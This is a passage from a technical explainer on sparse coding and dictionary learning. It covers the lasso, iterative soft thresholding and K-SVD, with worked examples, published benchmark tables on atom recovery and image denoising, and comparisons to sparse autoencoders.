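Real data contain noise, and there is no reason to reproduce the noise exactly. The noisy form of basis pursuit, which statisticians call the lasso, therefore allows some error:

minimise ½‖y − Dx‖² + λ‖x‖₁.

This is the objective that follows from a Laplace prior on the coefficients. (Without the factor ½, one has to double λ to get the same code.)

With a single atom, the solution is easy to work out. Let z be the inner product of y with the atom. Apart from a constant, the objective is ½(z − x)² + λ|x|. For a positive x its derivative is x − z + λ, which is zero at x = z − λ. If z is between −λ and λ, any move away from zero raises the penalty by more than it lowers the error, so the best coefficient is exactly zero. The complete rule, soft thresholding, is

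x = sign(z) · max(|z| − λ, 0).

With λ = 0.5, an inner product of 0.4 becomes 0 and one of 3 becomes 2.5. Both changes occur because the ℓ1 penalty rises at the same rate λ whatever the coefficient's size. It can therefore keep a small coefficient at zero, but it also shrinks a large one that clearly belongs in the code. A squared penalty is flat at zero, so it would not remove the small coefficient. A penalty on the number of nonzeros would leave the large one at 3. The ReLU form of the sparse autoencoder also has an ℓ1 penalty, so its training also favours coefficients that are too small.

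For (3,1) and any λ below 2.41, the lasso's code is

(2 − 0.59λ, 0, 1.41 − 0.59λ).

With λ = 0.5 the code is (1.71, 0, 1.12), which reconstructs the vector as (2.5, 0.79). Keeping the support and recomputing its coefficients by least squares undoes the shrinkage and gives (2, 0, √2) again. Exact basis pursuit doesn't need this correction because its code must reproduce y.

Lowering λ gradually also shows why the lasso and orthogonal matching pursuit choose different atoms. Above λ = 3 the code is zero. Then the horizontal atom enters, and its coefficient grows as 3 − λ. At λ = 2.41 the coefficient is 0.59 and the residual is (2.41, 1), which has the same inner product, 2.41, with the horizontal and diagonal atoms, so the diagonal atom enters next. Orthogonal matching pursuit instead gives the horizontal atom its full coefficient of 3 immediately. This removes the horizontal part of the residual,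 which the diagonal atom could have partly represented, and leaves only the vertical part.

Bruckstein and colleagues describe algorithms that follow this path. LARS adds one atom at a time, like orthogonal matching pursuit, but it keeps the residual's inner products with all active atoms equal in absolute value, where orthogonal matching pursuit makes them zero. If atoms can also leave the support, LARS becomes the homotopy algorithm, which solves the ℓ1 problem exactly.

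### Iterative soft thresholding

With an orthogonal basis, the lasso needs only one soft thresholding of the inner products. When atoms overlap, the algorithm has to repeat the thresholding and correct for the overlap:

1. Set x to zero and choose a step size η no larger than 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD.
2. Compute the residual r = y − Dx.
3. Move the coefficients to z = x + ηDᵀr, which lowers the squared error.
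4. Apply soft thresholding with the threshold ηλ to every entry of z to get the new x.
5. Stop when x hardly changes. Otherwise return to step 2.

Each iteration multiplies once by D and once by Dᵀ, which takes about 2md multiplications. Bruckstein and colleagues give a variant that applies the full threshold λ and then searches for the best point between the old code and the new one.

For the three-atom dictionary L is 2, so η can be 0.5. With y = (3,1) and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 and the first iterations are:

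| Iteration | Horizontal | Vertical | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 1.71 | 0 | 1.12 |

The first iteration activates all three atoms because it treats their inner products separately. The second iteration accounts for the diagonal atom already explaining most of the vertical part of the vector, so the vertical coefficient falls to zero.

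The first iteration is one matrix multiplication followed by a threshold. A ReLU autoencoder's encoder does the same, except that it treats negative values differently. The encoder does not make the corrections that later iterations make, but researchers have also trained networks that carry out several iterations.

### Speed, similar atoms and settings

Chen and colleagues timed matching pursuit and basis pursuit on the same signals, using a 1990s workstation. The times are in seconds:

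| Signal | Samples | Matching pursuit | Basis pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cosines of similar frequency | 256 | 0.7 | 7.5 |
| Mixture of six atoms | 1,024 | 2.7 | 11.7 |
| Sudden onset, then a decaying wave | 1,024 | 50.6 | 448.2 |
| Steady wave plus one of varying frequency | 1,024 | 182.9 | 150.2 |

The absolute times are long out of date, but basis pursuit took between four and eleven times as long as matching pursuit on three of the four signals. Matching pursuit lost its advantage on the other signal because its running time depends on how many atoms it selects. Basis pursuit also slows down when more accuracy is required, taking about eight hours on the decaying wave at a stricter setting. The version that allows for noise took three minutes on a noisy copy. Bruckstein and colleagues consider orthogonal matching pursuit impractical for very large problems because it has to handle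 individual atoms. Iterative thresholding only multiplies by D and Dᵀ, which a fast transform can do without storing the matrix.

The two cosines in the first row also test how the methods handle nearly parallel atoms. Matching pursuit began with a frequency between the two true ones and then added a long series of corrections, while basis pursuit found both. Orthogonal matching pursuit would make the same first choice, which would use up one of the two atoms it can select when k = 2. Chen and colleagues chose this example to show a strength of their own method, and needed a stricter accuracy setting to get the result.

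If two atoms are almost identical, no method can reliably choose between them. For example, if the dictionary contains the horizontal atom and a copy of it rotated by one degree, a greedy algorithm picks the horizontal atom first for the vector (3, 0.02) but the copy for (3, 0.03), so a little noise can change which atom is selected. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a coefficient of 2 on one atom has the same ℓ1 norm as coefficients of 1 on each of two identical atoms. Iterative thresholding also becomes slow. If two active atoms have an inner product of 0.99, it can take about 138 iterations to halve the error in how the coefficient is divided between them, compared with about two iterations for an inner product of 0.5.

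On random dictionaries, where pairs of similar atoms are rare, the methods perform similarly. Bruckstein and colleagues drew a dictionary of 200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, generated vectors from known sparse codes, and repeated the test 100 times for each number of active atoms. Orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit both recovered codes with up to 26 active atoms. Beyond that, orthogonal matching pursuit did somewhat better, but its advantage disappeared when the nonzero coefficients were all 1 or −1 instead of Gaussian. This is probably because a few Gaussian coefficients are much larger than the rest, which makes the first atoms easier to choose.

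The methods also differ in what the user has to choose. Greedy algorithms require either k or an error tolerance, and Aharon and colleagues note that switching between the two only requires a different stopping rule. A fixed k gives a simple vector as many atoms as a complicated one, unless its error reaches zero sooner. A tolerance lets the number of atoms vary but requires an estimate of the noise. Exact basis pursuit has neither setting, so it fits any noise in the data.

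The lasso needs a value for λ, which doesn't directly set the number of atoms or the error. For (3,1), λ = 0.5 gives two atoms and λ = 2.5 gives one, but for (6,2) both values give two. If the noise in each entry has standard deviation σ, Chen and colleagues suggest λ = σ√(2 log m), which is about 3σ for 100 atoms. This is roughly the largest inner product that pure noise would have with any of m atoms, so the threshold removes most coefficients due to noise alone. They justified the rule for orthogonal bases and then applied it to overcomplete dictionaries.

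## How does K-SVD learn a dictionary?

Like most dictionary learning methods, K-SVD alternates between coding the data and improving the dictionary, but it updates one atom at a time and recomputes that atom's coefficients along with it. Aharon and colleagues named it after K-means, which updates K cluster centres by computing K means. K-SVD updates K atoms by computing K singular value decompositions. (This K is the number of atoms, m in the notation used here, and has nothing to do with the sparsity level k.)

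### Starting from K-means

K-means assigns each data vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned vectors, and repeats. In the notation Y ≈ DX, the centres are the columns of D, and each code in X has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Neither step can raise the squared error, because the nearest centre is the best choice for each vector and the mean is the best centre for each cluster.

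Allowing only the coefficient 1 wastes atoms when vectors share a direction but differ in length. For the points (1,1) and (3,3), K-means with one centre places it at (2,2), which leaves a total squared error of 4. If the coefficient can vary, the diagonal atom (1,1)/√2 reproduces both points exactly, with coefficients of √2 and 3√2. This variant, gain-shape vector quantisation, is dictionary learning with k = 1. It groups vectors that lie near the same line through the origin, even if they are far apart.

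K-SVD lets each vector combine several atoms, which makes the atoms harder to update. In K-means, each vector belongs to one cluster, so moving one centre doesn't affect where the others should be. When a vector is a sum of three atoms, the best position for each depends on the other two.

### Updating one atom

K-SVD deals with this by holding all the atoms except one fixed. Let gⱼ be the row of X that contains the coefficients of atom j, one for each data vector. The product DX is then a sum with one term per atom:

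DX = d₁g₁ + d₂g₂ + … + dₘgₘ.

To update atom j, subtract all the other terms from the data and call the result E. The total squared error becomes

‖Y − DX‖² = ‖E − dⱼgⱼ‖².

Each column of E is what remains of one data vector after subtracting the other atoms' contributions. The term dⱼgⱼ is a column times a row, so its columns are all multiples of dⱼ and it has rank one. The task is to find the rank-one matrix closest to E.

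The singular value decomposition (SVD) solves this problem exactly. It writes any matrix as a sum

E = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the vectors u have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the same holds for the vectors v, and the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are never negative. The first term is the closest rank-one matrix, and the squared error it leaves is s₂² + s₃² + …. The new atom is therefore u₁, and its new coefficients are s₁v₁ᵀ. The atom already has length 1, so it doesn't need rescaling.

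The vector u₁ is the direction along which the columns of E have the largest total squared length. An atom update thus resembles a small PCA that keeps only one direction and doesn't subtract the mean.

However, applying the SVD to all of E would destroy the sparsity of the codes. The new coefficient for a data vector is the inner product of u₁ with that vector's column of E, which is zero only if the two are exactly orthogonal. This almost never happens with real data, so a vector whose code did not use the atom would receive a small nonzero coefficient on it. After one pass through the dictionary, nearly every code would contain all m atoms.

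K-SVD avoids this by keeping only the columns of E for data vectors that already use the atom. The other vectors keep their coefficient of zero. The complete algorithm is:

1. Start with m atoms of length 1, for example m data vectors after rescaling.
2. Code every data vector with a pursuit algorithm, allowing at most k atoms.
3. For the first atom, find the data vectors that use it and compute E for these vectors only.
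4. Compute the SVD of this smaller matrix. Replace the atom with u₁ and its nonzero coefficients with s₁v₁ᵀ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other atom, always using the newest atoms and coefficients.
6. Return to step 2 until the error stops falling.

Steps 3 to 5 can remove an atom from a code, if its new coefficient is zero, but they can never add one. An algorithm that skipped step 2 and only updated atoms would therefore restrict each data vector to its initial choice of atoms, and Aharon and colleagues warn that it would get stuck in a local minimum.

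### A worked update

Suppose that two data vectors use the horizontal atom (1,0), with coefficients of 2 and 1. After subtracting what the other atoms contribute, (2,1) remains of one vector and (1,2) of the other. The restricted error matrix has these as its columns:

E = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

With the old atom, the errors are (0,1) and (0,2), so the squared error is 1 + 4 = 5.

One way to improve the atom is to keep the coefficients at 2 and 1 and solve for the atom by least squares. This gives (2 × (2,1) + 1 × (1,2)) / (2² + 1²) = (1, 0.8). The errors are then (0, −0.6) and (0, 1.2), and the squared error falls to 1.8.

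K-SVD changes the coefficients too. The singular values of E are 3 and 1, and u₁ and v₁ are both (1,1)/√2. The new atom is u₁, and both coefficients become 3/√2 ≈ 2.12. This approximates both columns of E by (1.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 1, the square of the second singular value.

| | Atom | Coefficients | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (1, 0) | 2 and 1 | 5 |
| New atom, old coefficients | (1, 0.8) | 2 and 1 | 1.8 |
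| K-SVD | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.12 and 2.12 | 1 |

The old coefficients, 2 and 1, suited an atom that could explain only the horizontal parts of the two vectors. They give the first vector twice as much weight as the second, even though the two are equally long, so they pull the new atom towards the first. The new atom, (1, 0.8), has length 1.28, and shortening it to length 1 without adjusting the coefficients would raise the error to 2.19.

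A method that freezes the coefficients corrects them only in the next coding step. If the same two vectors still used the atom, that correction would reduce the error to 1.10. K-SVD uses the corrected coefficients immediately when it updates the next atom, and Aharon and colleagues attribute its faster convergence to this.

The same example shows how an unrestricted update reduces sparsity. If we add a third data vector that doesn't use the atom and has an error of (0.2, 0.2), including it in E leaves the new atom unchanged but gives the third vector a coefficient of 0.28. The total error falls by only 0.08, and the third vector now uses one more atom.

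### Does K-SVD really generalise K-means?

Aharon and colleagues describe K-SVD as a direct generalisation of K-means. When k = 1, each data vector uses only one atom, so there are no other atoms' contributions to subtract, and E consists of the data vectors that use the atom being updated. The atom updates don't affect each other, so their order doesn't matter. If the coefficients must also be 1, the best atom is the mean of the vectors that use it, as in K-means.

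Sahoo and Makur (2013), in *Dictionary Training for Sparse Representation as Generalization of K-Means Clustering*, object that K-SVD does not reduce to K-means. Sadeghi, Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2013), in *Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, explain that the SVD always returns an atom of length 1 and coefficients of any size, so after one update the coefficients are no longer all 0 or 1. To get K-means, one has to replace the SVD with the mean.

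The K-means problem is a special case of the K-SVD problem with extra constraints, but running K-SVD unchanged with k = 1 gives gain-shape quantisation rather than K-means. Sahoo and Makur proposed an alternative that does reduce to K-means. It updates the atoms in sequence but leaves the coefficients unchanged, like the update that gave an error of 1.8 in the worked example. It therefore loses the joint update of atoms and coefficients that made K-SVD attractive.

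### When the error is certain to fall

An atom update can never raise the total error, because the old atom and its coefficients are among the rank-one matrices that the SVD could have chosen. If the coding step never raised the error either, the error would fall or stay the same in every round. Since it can't go below zero, it would have to level off. Aharon and colleagues conclude that the algorithm would then converge to a local minimum, a dictionary that no small change can improve. (Strictly speaking, a falling error shows only that the error settles, and further argument is needed to show that the dictionary has reached a local minimum.)

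Pursuit algorithms don't always satisfy this condition. Suppose the atoms are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (2,2,1)/3, with k = 2 and the data vector (1,1,0). Coefficients of 1 on the first two atoms reproduce the vector exactly. But the vector's inner products with the three atoms are 1, 1 and 1.33, so orthogonal matching pursuit selects the third atom first. Whichever atom it adds next, the squared error is 0.2. If an earlier round had found the exact code before the third atom moved to its present position, coding the vector again would raise the squared error from 0 to 0.2.

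A simple safeguard is to refit the coefficients on each vector's old support and keep the result if its error is lower than the new code's. Aharon and colleagues describe this option but never needed it, because the algorithm converged in all their experiments. They expect pursuit algorithms to perform well when k is small compared with the dimension d.

Even with perfect coding, K-SVD can stop at a poor dictionary. Take one data vector of length 1 on each of the horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines, and let k = 1. Suppose two atoms are both horizontal and the third lies halfway between the vertical and diagonal lines. The vertical and diagonal vectors each have an inner product of 0.92 with the halfway atom, so the coding step assigns both to it. The SVD leaves this atom where it is, because no other single atom fits the two vectors better. Further iterations change nothing, and the squared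 error stays at 0.29, although a dictionary with one atom on each line would have zero error.

### Repairing a dictionary that is stuck

Aharon and colleagues found that two repairs helped K-SVD avoid such traps. One replaces an atom that too few data vectors use. The other replaces one atom of each pair that is almost the same, with an absolute inner product above some threshold. In both cases the new atom is the data vector that the rest of the dictionary represents worst, rescaled to length 1.

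In the example, the duplicate rule gets the dictionary unstuck by replacing one of the two horizontal atoms with the vector that is represented worst. The vertical and diagonal vectors tie for worst. If the vertical vector becomes the new atom, the next coding step represents that vector without the halfway atom. Only the diagonal vector still uses the halfway atom, so the SVD aligns that atom with the diagonal, and the error drops to zero.

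The repairs have drawbacks. Removing an atom can raise the error until the next coding step, so the guarantee of a falling error doesn't cover them. Aharon and colleagues justify replacing rarely used atoms by assuming that all atoms are equally important. If the data contain a real but rare component, its atom will be rarely used too, and the rule may discard it. The worst-represented vector, which replaces the discarded atom, can also be an outlier that resembles nothing else in the data.

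They also tried updating all the atoms in parallel, each from the same old coefficients. This version converged too, but to a worse solution, and it typically needed more than four times as many iterations. Parallel updates can correct the same error twice. For example, suppose one data vector uses two atoms that no other vector uses, and the code leaves an error r. In the sequential version, updating the first atom removes r, so the second has nothing left to correct. In the parallel version, both atoms add r to their contributions, so the reconstruction overshoots by r and the error is as large as before.

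Among the pursuit algorithms, FOCUSS gave the most improvement per iteration, but orthogonal matching pursuit made K-SVD much faster overall. Aharon and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit in their main experiments.

### Recovering a known dictionary

Aharon and colleagues tested whether K-SVD finds the right atoms by generating data from a dictionary they knew. They filled a 20 by 50 matrix with random numbers and rescaled its columns to length 1. Then they created 1,500 data vectors, each a combination of three randomly chosen atoms with random coefficients, so each atom appeared in about 90 vectors. There are 19,600 ways to choose three atoms out of 50, so the data could include at most 8% of the possible combinations.

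The experiment covered three noise levels, with signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20 and 30 decibels, and a case without noise. At 10 decibels the signal has ten times the energy of the noise, and at 20 a hundred times. K-SVD used data vectors as its initial atoms and ran for up to 80 iterations. An atom counted as recovered if its absolute inner product with the closest learned atom was above 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. Each noise level had 50 trials.

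Aharon and colleagues compared K-SVD with the method of optimal directions (MOD), which recomputes the whole dictionary with the coefficients fixed, and the method of Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues, which puts a prior on the dictionary. Aharon and colleagues claim that K-SVD performed better, but note that the method with a prior came closer when it had more iterations and a different dictionary size, such as 30 atoms. That method also used FOCUSS for coding, while the other two used orthogonal matching pursuit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dictionary update.

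In *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein report a similar test with a smaller dictionary but denser codes. They used 30 atoms in 20 dimensions and 1,000 data vectors with seven active atoms each. K-SVD recovered 94% to 100% of the atoms at signal-to-noise ratios of 20 decibels or more, and most runs ended after 100 to 150 iterations. Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues had reported similar recovery rates with three to five times as many iterations. On this evidence, K-SVD's main advantage in an easy setting was speed.

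Sadeghi and colleagues later repeated the 20 by 50 test with MOD and a method called MDU. Smith and Elad had developed MDU from the same idea as K-SVD, keeping the supports fixed while changing both atoms and coefficients, but it updates the whole dictionary at once. The percentages of recovered atoms, averaged over 30 trials, were:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | MOD, k = 3 | MDU, k = 3 | MOD, k = 5 | MDU, k = 5 |
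|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 85.4 | 87.9 | 7.7 | 23.6 |
| 20 dB | 91.5 | 91.9 | 87.9 | 91.7 |
| 30 dB | 88.9 | 92.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 |
| 100 dB | 90.6 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 93.3 |

Updating the coefficients along with the atoms made a large difference only in the hardest case, with five active atoms and strong noise. Elsewhere in the table, MDU was ahead by less than four percentage points, except with k = 4, where MOD was slightly better at two of the four noise levels. With k = 3, MDU took 19.5 seconds on average and MOD took 2.1. The gap between K-SVD and MDU could be different, but the results suggest that MOD is more competitive on small problems than the case for K-SVD implied.

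In the bottom row, at 100 decibels, there is practically no noise, yet both methods still missed three to five of the 50 atoms on average. Local minima are a likely reason. *Dictionary learning* (2018) similarly reports that K-SVD usually recovers 90% to 100% of the atoms from a random start on synthetic data. In related theoretical work, Schnass studied when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the K-SVD objective.

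The conditions in all of these tests favour the algorithms, because the data come from a sparse model, every atom is about equally common, the atoms in each code are chosen independently, and the algorithm knows the correct k.

### Learning from photographs of faces

Natural images have no known dictionary to compare with, so Aharon and colleagues tested how useful the learned atoms were. They cut 11,000 patches of 8 by 8 pixels from a database of face photographs and trained a dictionary of 441 atoms, using at most ten atoms to represent each patch. One atom had the same value in every pixel and stayed fixed during training. It represented the average brightness of each patch, so the other atoms represented variations around that average.

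They compared this dictionary with two fixed ones of the same size. The Haar dictionary consists of step patterns at different sizes and positions, and the overcomplete DCT dictionary consists of cosine waves at different frequencies. All the results come from one face photograph, which they divided into 594 patches and had not used for training.

In the first test they deleted random pixels and tried to fill them in. Orthogonal matching pursuit found a sparse code using only the remaining pixels, with each atom cut down to the same pixels and rescaled. The complete atoms then provided values for the missing ones. The typical errors per pixel (root mean square, converted here to a brightness scale from 0 to 255) were:

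| Missing pixels | Learned dictionary | Overcomplete DCT | Overcomplete Haar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.4 | 9.6 | 18.1 |
| 70% | 14.2 | 16.1 | 24.9 |

The learned dictionary was best in both cases and also used the fewest atoms. With 50% of pixels missing, it used 4.0 atoms per patch, compared with 4.8 for each of the others. Its lead over the cosine waves shrank from 23% to 12% when more pixels were missing. The large gap to the Haar dictionary is due more to how poorly step patterns suit faces than to the benefits of learning.

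The second test was compression. Storing a patch means recording how many atoms it uses, which ones, and their coefficients. Identifying one of 441 atoms takes up to 9 bits, which can be as many as the coefficient itself takes. The ordinary DCT, the orthogonal basis used in JPEG, doesn't need these bits because its coefficients come in a fixed order.

At about 0.7 bits per pixel, the learned dictionary reached a quality of 34.2 decibels (higher is better), while both the overcomplete and the ordinary DCT reached 32.4. The 1.8-decibel difference means the squared error was about a third lower. The overcomplete DCT has 441 cosine waves instead of 64 but did no better at this rate, so the gain came from fitting the atoms to faces, not just from having more of them. Below 1.5 bits per pixel, the learned dictionary was up to 1 or 2 decibels better than the alternatives.

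This calculation leaves out the size of the dictionary. Rubinstein (2010) points out in *Sparsity-Based Signal Models and the Sparse K-SVD Algorithm* that whoever decodes the image must already have the dictionary. The 441 atoms contain 28,224 numbers, and the test photograph has only 38,016 pixels, so sending the dictionary with one image would defeat the purpose of compressing it. This kind of compression makes sense only if sender and receiver share a dictionary for many similar images. Aharon and colleagues presented both tests as a proof of concept and wrote that large-scale use would need further work.

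### A faster atom update

K-SVD computes one SVD per atom in every round, and the matrices grow with the number of training vectors. Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad (2008), in *Efficient Implementation of the K-SVD Algorithm using Batch Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, argue that the SVDs don't need to be exact, because the algorithm reaches only a local minimum anyway and its convergence argument requires each update to lower the error, not to minimise it.

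Their approximate K-SVD replaces the SVD with a single pass of two simple steps. With g now a column containing the atom's old coefficients, it computes

d ← Eg / ‖Eg‖, then g ← Eᵀd.

The first step finds the best unit-length atom for the old coefficients, and the second finds the best coefficients for the new atom. In the worked example, the atom becomes (0.78, 0.62) and the coefficients become 2.19 and 2.03. The squared error falls from 5 to 1.10 after one pass and would fall to 1.001 after a second, compared with 1 for the exact update. Repeating the steps leads to the SVD solution unless the old coefficients are at right angles to v₁. Rubinstein and colleagues found that one pass generally gave results very close to those of the full computation.

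This version also saves memory because it never builds E. It needs only the products of E with a vector, which it computes directly from the data, the dictionary and the codes.

The non-negative variant of K-SVD uses almost the same two steps but allows no negative numbers in the atoms or coefficients, since it is meant for data whose components can only add up. To update an atom, Aharon and colleagues start from the SVD solution, set its negative entries to zero, and then alternately update the atom and its coefficients, removing negative values each time. They try both signs of u₁ and v₁ because the SVD doesn't determine the sign. The modified coding step first solves a non-negative version of the ℓ1 problem, then keeps the largest coefficients and refits them by non-negative least squares. Sparse autoencoders with a ReLU also require non-negative codes but allow atoms with negative entries.

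### Faster coding of many vectors

With the faster atom update, coding takes most of the time. Orthogonal matching pursuit normally compares every new residual with every atom, which repeats much of the same work when thousands of vectors share a dictionary. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore compute the inner products between all pairs of atoms once, as the matrix G = DᵀD, and use them for every vector.

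The vector (3,1) has inner products of 3, 1 and 2.83 with the horizontal, vertical and diagonal atoms. The algorithm chooses the horizontal atom with a coefficient of 3. This atom's inner products with the three atoms are 1, 0 and 0.71, and subtracting three times these values from the vector's inner products gives 0, 1 and 0.71. These are the atoms' inner products with the new residual, (0,1), found without computing the residual itself. The algorithm chooses the vertical atom next, as ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit does.

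Stopping at a given error is harder without computing the residual. But the residual is always orthogonal to the reconstruction, so the squared error equals ‖y‖² − xᵀGx. In the example, it is 10 − 9 = 1 after the first choice. Rubinstein and colleagues update this value at each step with very little extra computation.

The method, called Batch-OMP, gives the same codes as ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit. For 512 atoms in 256 dimensions and k = 8, the two need the following numbers of operations, in millions:

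| Vectors to code | Ordinary | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 67.4 |
| 100 | 214 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 2,143 | 375 |
| 100,000 | 214,272 | 30,838 |

Computing G makes the batch version far slower than the ordinary one for a single vector, but the batch version is already faster for 100 vectors and needs about a seventh of the operations for 100,000. In a timing test on image patches, Rubinstein (2010) reports that the batch version took 4.5 seconds per 1,000 patches and the ordinary one took 61.

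With both changes, a full round of K-SVD on the face data would take about 1.5 billion operations by Rubinstein and colleagues' formula, roughly four fifths of them for coding. That is a small amount of work for a modern computer. The algorithm also avoids MOD's matrix inverse.

Batch-OMP brings back a similar limit, however, because G has one entry for every pair of atoms. For Gao and colleagues' 16-million-atom autoencoder, G would be as large as the matrix that MOD has to invert. Ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit doesn't need G, but it is slower, and K-SVD would still have to update 16 million atoms one after another in every round. Researchers have since adapted K-SVD to larger problems, most recently in DB-KSVD (2025).

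## What were learned dictionaries used for, and how well did they work?

Image denoising was an early success for K-SVD. In *Image Denoising Via Sparse and Redundant Representations Over Learned Dictionaries*, Elad and Aharon (2006) added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of a photograph, then tried to recover the original with a method that requires σ as an input.

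Sparse coding can remove noise because noise has no preferred direction. In a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, it spreads evenly over all 64 dimensions, while most of the image content lies along a few atoms. A reconstruction from k atoms keeps only the noise that lies in their k-dimensional subspace, which is about k/64 of the noise energy. (In practice it keeps somewhat more, because the noise also influences which atoms the pursuit algorithm picks.)

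### Denoising with overlapping patches

K-SVD can only handle small patches, so Elad and Aharon denoised each patch separately and then combined the results:

1. Cut the noisy image into all its overlapping 8 by 8 patches. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 62,001 of them.
2. Start with an overcomplete DCT dictionary of 256 cosine patterns.
3. Code every patch with orthogonal matching pursuit, adding atoms until the typical error per pixel falls below 1.15σ.
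4. Update the atoms with K-SVD, and repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times.
5. Put the reconstructed patches back in place and average them where they overlap, together with a little of the noisy image.

The error limit in step 3 is close to σ because the true patch differs from the noisy one by about that much per pixel, and a closer fit would reproduce noise. Elad and Aharon found the factor 1.15 by trial. The patches needed 2.96 atoms on average with σ = 10 and only 1.12 with σ = 20. Stronger noise therefore leads to reconstructions with fewer atoms, which lose more fine detail.

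Most pixels lie in 64 different patches, so they have 64 estimates. The final value is

(λ × noisy value + sum of the 64 estimates) / (λ + 64), with λ = 30/σ.

For σ = 20, λ is 1.5 and the noisy value has a weight of about 2%. Averaging cancels some of the errors in the estimates and avoids visible edges between patches. This procedure learns the dictionary entirely from the noisy image.

### How much did learning the atoms help?

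The usual measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 log₁₀(255²/mean squared error) decibels. Averaged over the test images and all noise levels below σ = 50, the fixed DCT dictionary reached 34.45 decibels and the dictionary learned from the noisy image reached 34.86, which corresponds to about 9% less squared error. Elad and Aharon also trained a general dictionary on 100,000 patches from clean, unrelated photographs, and it did no better than the DCT. Learning helped when it adapted the atoms to one image, much as the dictionary trained on faces had suited other faces. The advantage was clearest on a photograph with a lot of fine texture.

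Having more atoms than dimensions mattered even less. Elad and Aharon tried dictionaries of 64, 128, 256 and 512 atoms on one image with σ = 15. The smallest was not overcomplete, since it had 64 atoms in 64 dimensions. Larger dictionaries generally did better, but by at most 0.16 decibels.

The strongest competitor in their experiments was a wavelet method by Portilla and colleagues, which averaged 34.62 decibels. Elad and Aharon's conference paper, *Image Denoising Via Learned Dictionaries and Sparse representation*, gives the results for individual images:

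| Image | Wavelets, σ = 20 | K-SVD, σ = 20 | Wavelets, σ = 100 | K-SVD, σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 32.39 | 33.20 | 25.11 | 23.71 |
| Barbara | 30.32 | 30.83 | 22.61 | 21.89 |
| Lena | 32.66 | 32.38 | 25.64 | 24.46 |
| Fingerprint | 28.60 | 28.47 | 21.22 | 18.30 |

K-SVD performed better on some images at moderate noise but worse on all four at σ = 100. Elad and Aharon caution that very strong noise is hard to analyse because clipping brightness values to between 0 and 255 makes the noise non-Gaussian.

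### How other methods overtook it

K-SVD held its lead only briefly. The conference paper already noted that non-local means gave slightly better results, though it needed much more computation. Non-local means averages pixels whose surroundings look alike, even if the pixels are some distance apart.

BM3D also compares patches, stacking similar ones from across the image into a block and finding a sparse representation of the whole block at once. On 68 standard test photographs with σ = 25, it reached 28.57 decibels and K-SVD reached 28.28, according to the survey *Image Denoising* (2023). BM3D transforms its patches with a fixed DCT, so it outperformed K-SVD without learning any atoms.

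Neural networks trained on pairs of clean and noisy images then overtook both. The network in *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser* (2016) beat BM3D by about 0.6 decibels at three noise levels. *Image Denoising* concludes that supervised training has made earlier work on models of images obsolete "to a large extent".

Scetbon, Elad and Milanfar (2019), in *Deep K-SVD Denoising*, asked how much of the gap was due to the way K-SVD trains its dictionary. They kept the overlapping patches, sparse coding and averaging, but replaced orthogonal matching pursuit with a fixed number of soft-thresholding iterations so they could train the whole procedure as a network. A second, small network chose the penalty λ for each patch. After training on pairs of clean and noisy images, the method performed better than BM3D and the original K-SVD, but worse than the leading networks. The sparse model could therefore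 support much better denoising than K-SVD had achieved. But the improvement came from training the dictionary to remove noise rather than to represent patches sparsely, and the two goals need not lead to the same atoms.

### Learning from millions of examples

K-SVD and the method of optimal directions (MOD) process every training vector in each round, which becomes slow when there are millions of them. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) proposed an online method in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, which updates the dictionary after each vector or small batch.

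The idea follows from MOD's update, D = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, which depends on the data only through two matrices:

A = XXᵀ = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and B = YXᵀ = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ.

Both are sums with one term per data vector, so an algorithm can add each term as the vector arrives and then discard the vector:

1. Take a new vector y and compute its code x with the current dictionary, for example with the lasso.
2. Add xxᵀ to A and yxᵀ to B.
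3. For each atom in turn, replace dⱼ with dⱼ + (bⱼ − Daⱼ)/Aⱼⱼ, where aⱼ and bⱼ are column j of A and B. If the result is longer than 1, shorten it to length 1.
4. Return to step 1.

Before any shortening, step 3 gives the atom that minimises the squared error with the other atoms and all the codes fixed. In the worked K-SVD update, where the horizontal atom had coefficients of 2 and 1, A is 5 and B is (5,4). Step 3 adds ((5,4) − 5 × (1,0))/5 = (0, 0.8) to the atom, giving (1, 0.8). This is the least-squares atom from that example, but the algorithm no longer needs the two vectors to find it.

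For 256 atoms in 64 dimensions, the matrices A and B together hold 81,920 numbers, however many vectors the algorithm has seen. Storing a million patches would take 64 million numbers. Mairal and colleagues report that the method scales to data sets with millions of training samples.

The method doesn't use K-SVD's joint update of an atom and its coefficients. A and B also include codes computed with earlier versions of the dictionary. New codes would fit the current dictionary at least as well, so the accumulated objective can overstate the true one, but the difference shrinks as the dictionary settles. However, the dictionary starts to improve after the first few vectors instead of after a full pass through the data. Sparse autoencoders also learn from small batches, but they take gradient steps and don't store A, which has an entry for every pair of atoms.

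### Changing the dictionary and the encoder separately

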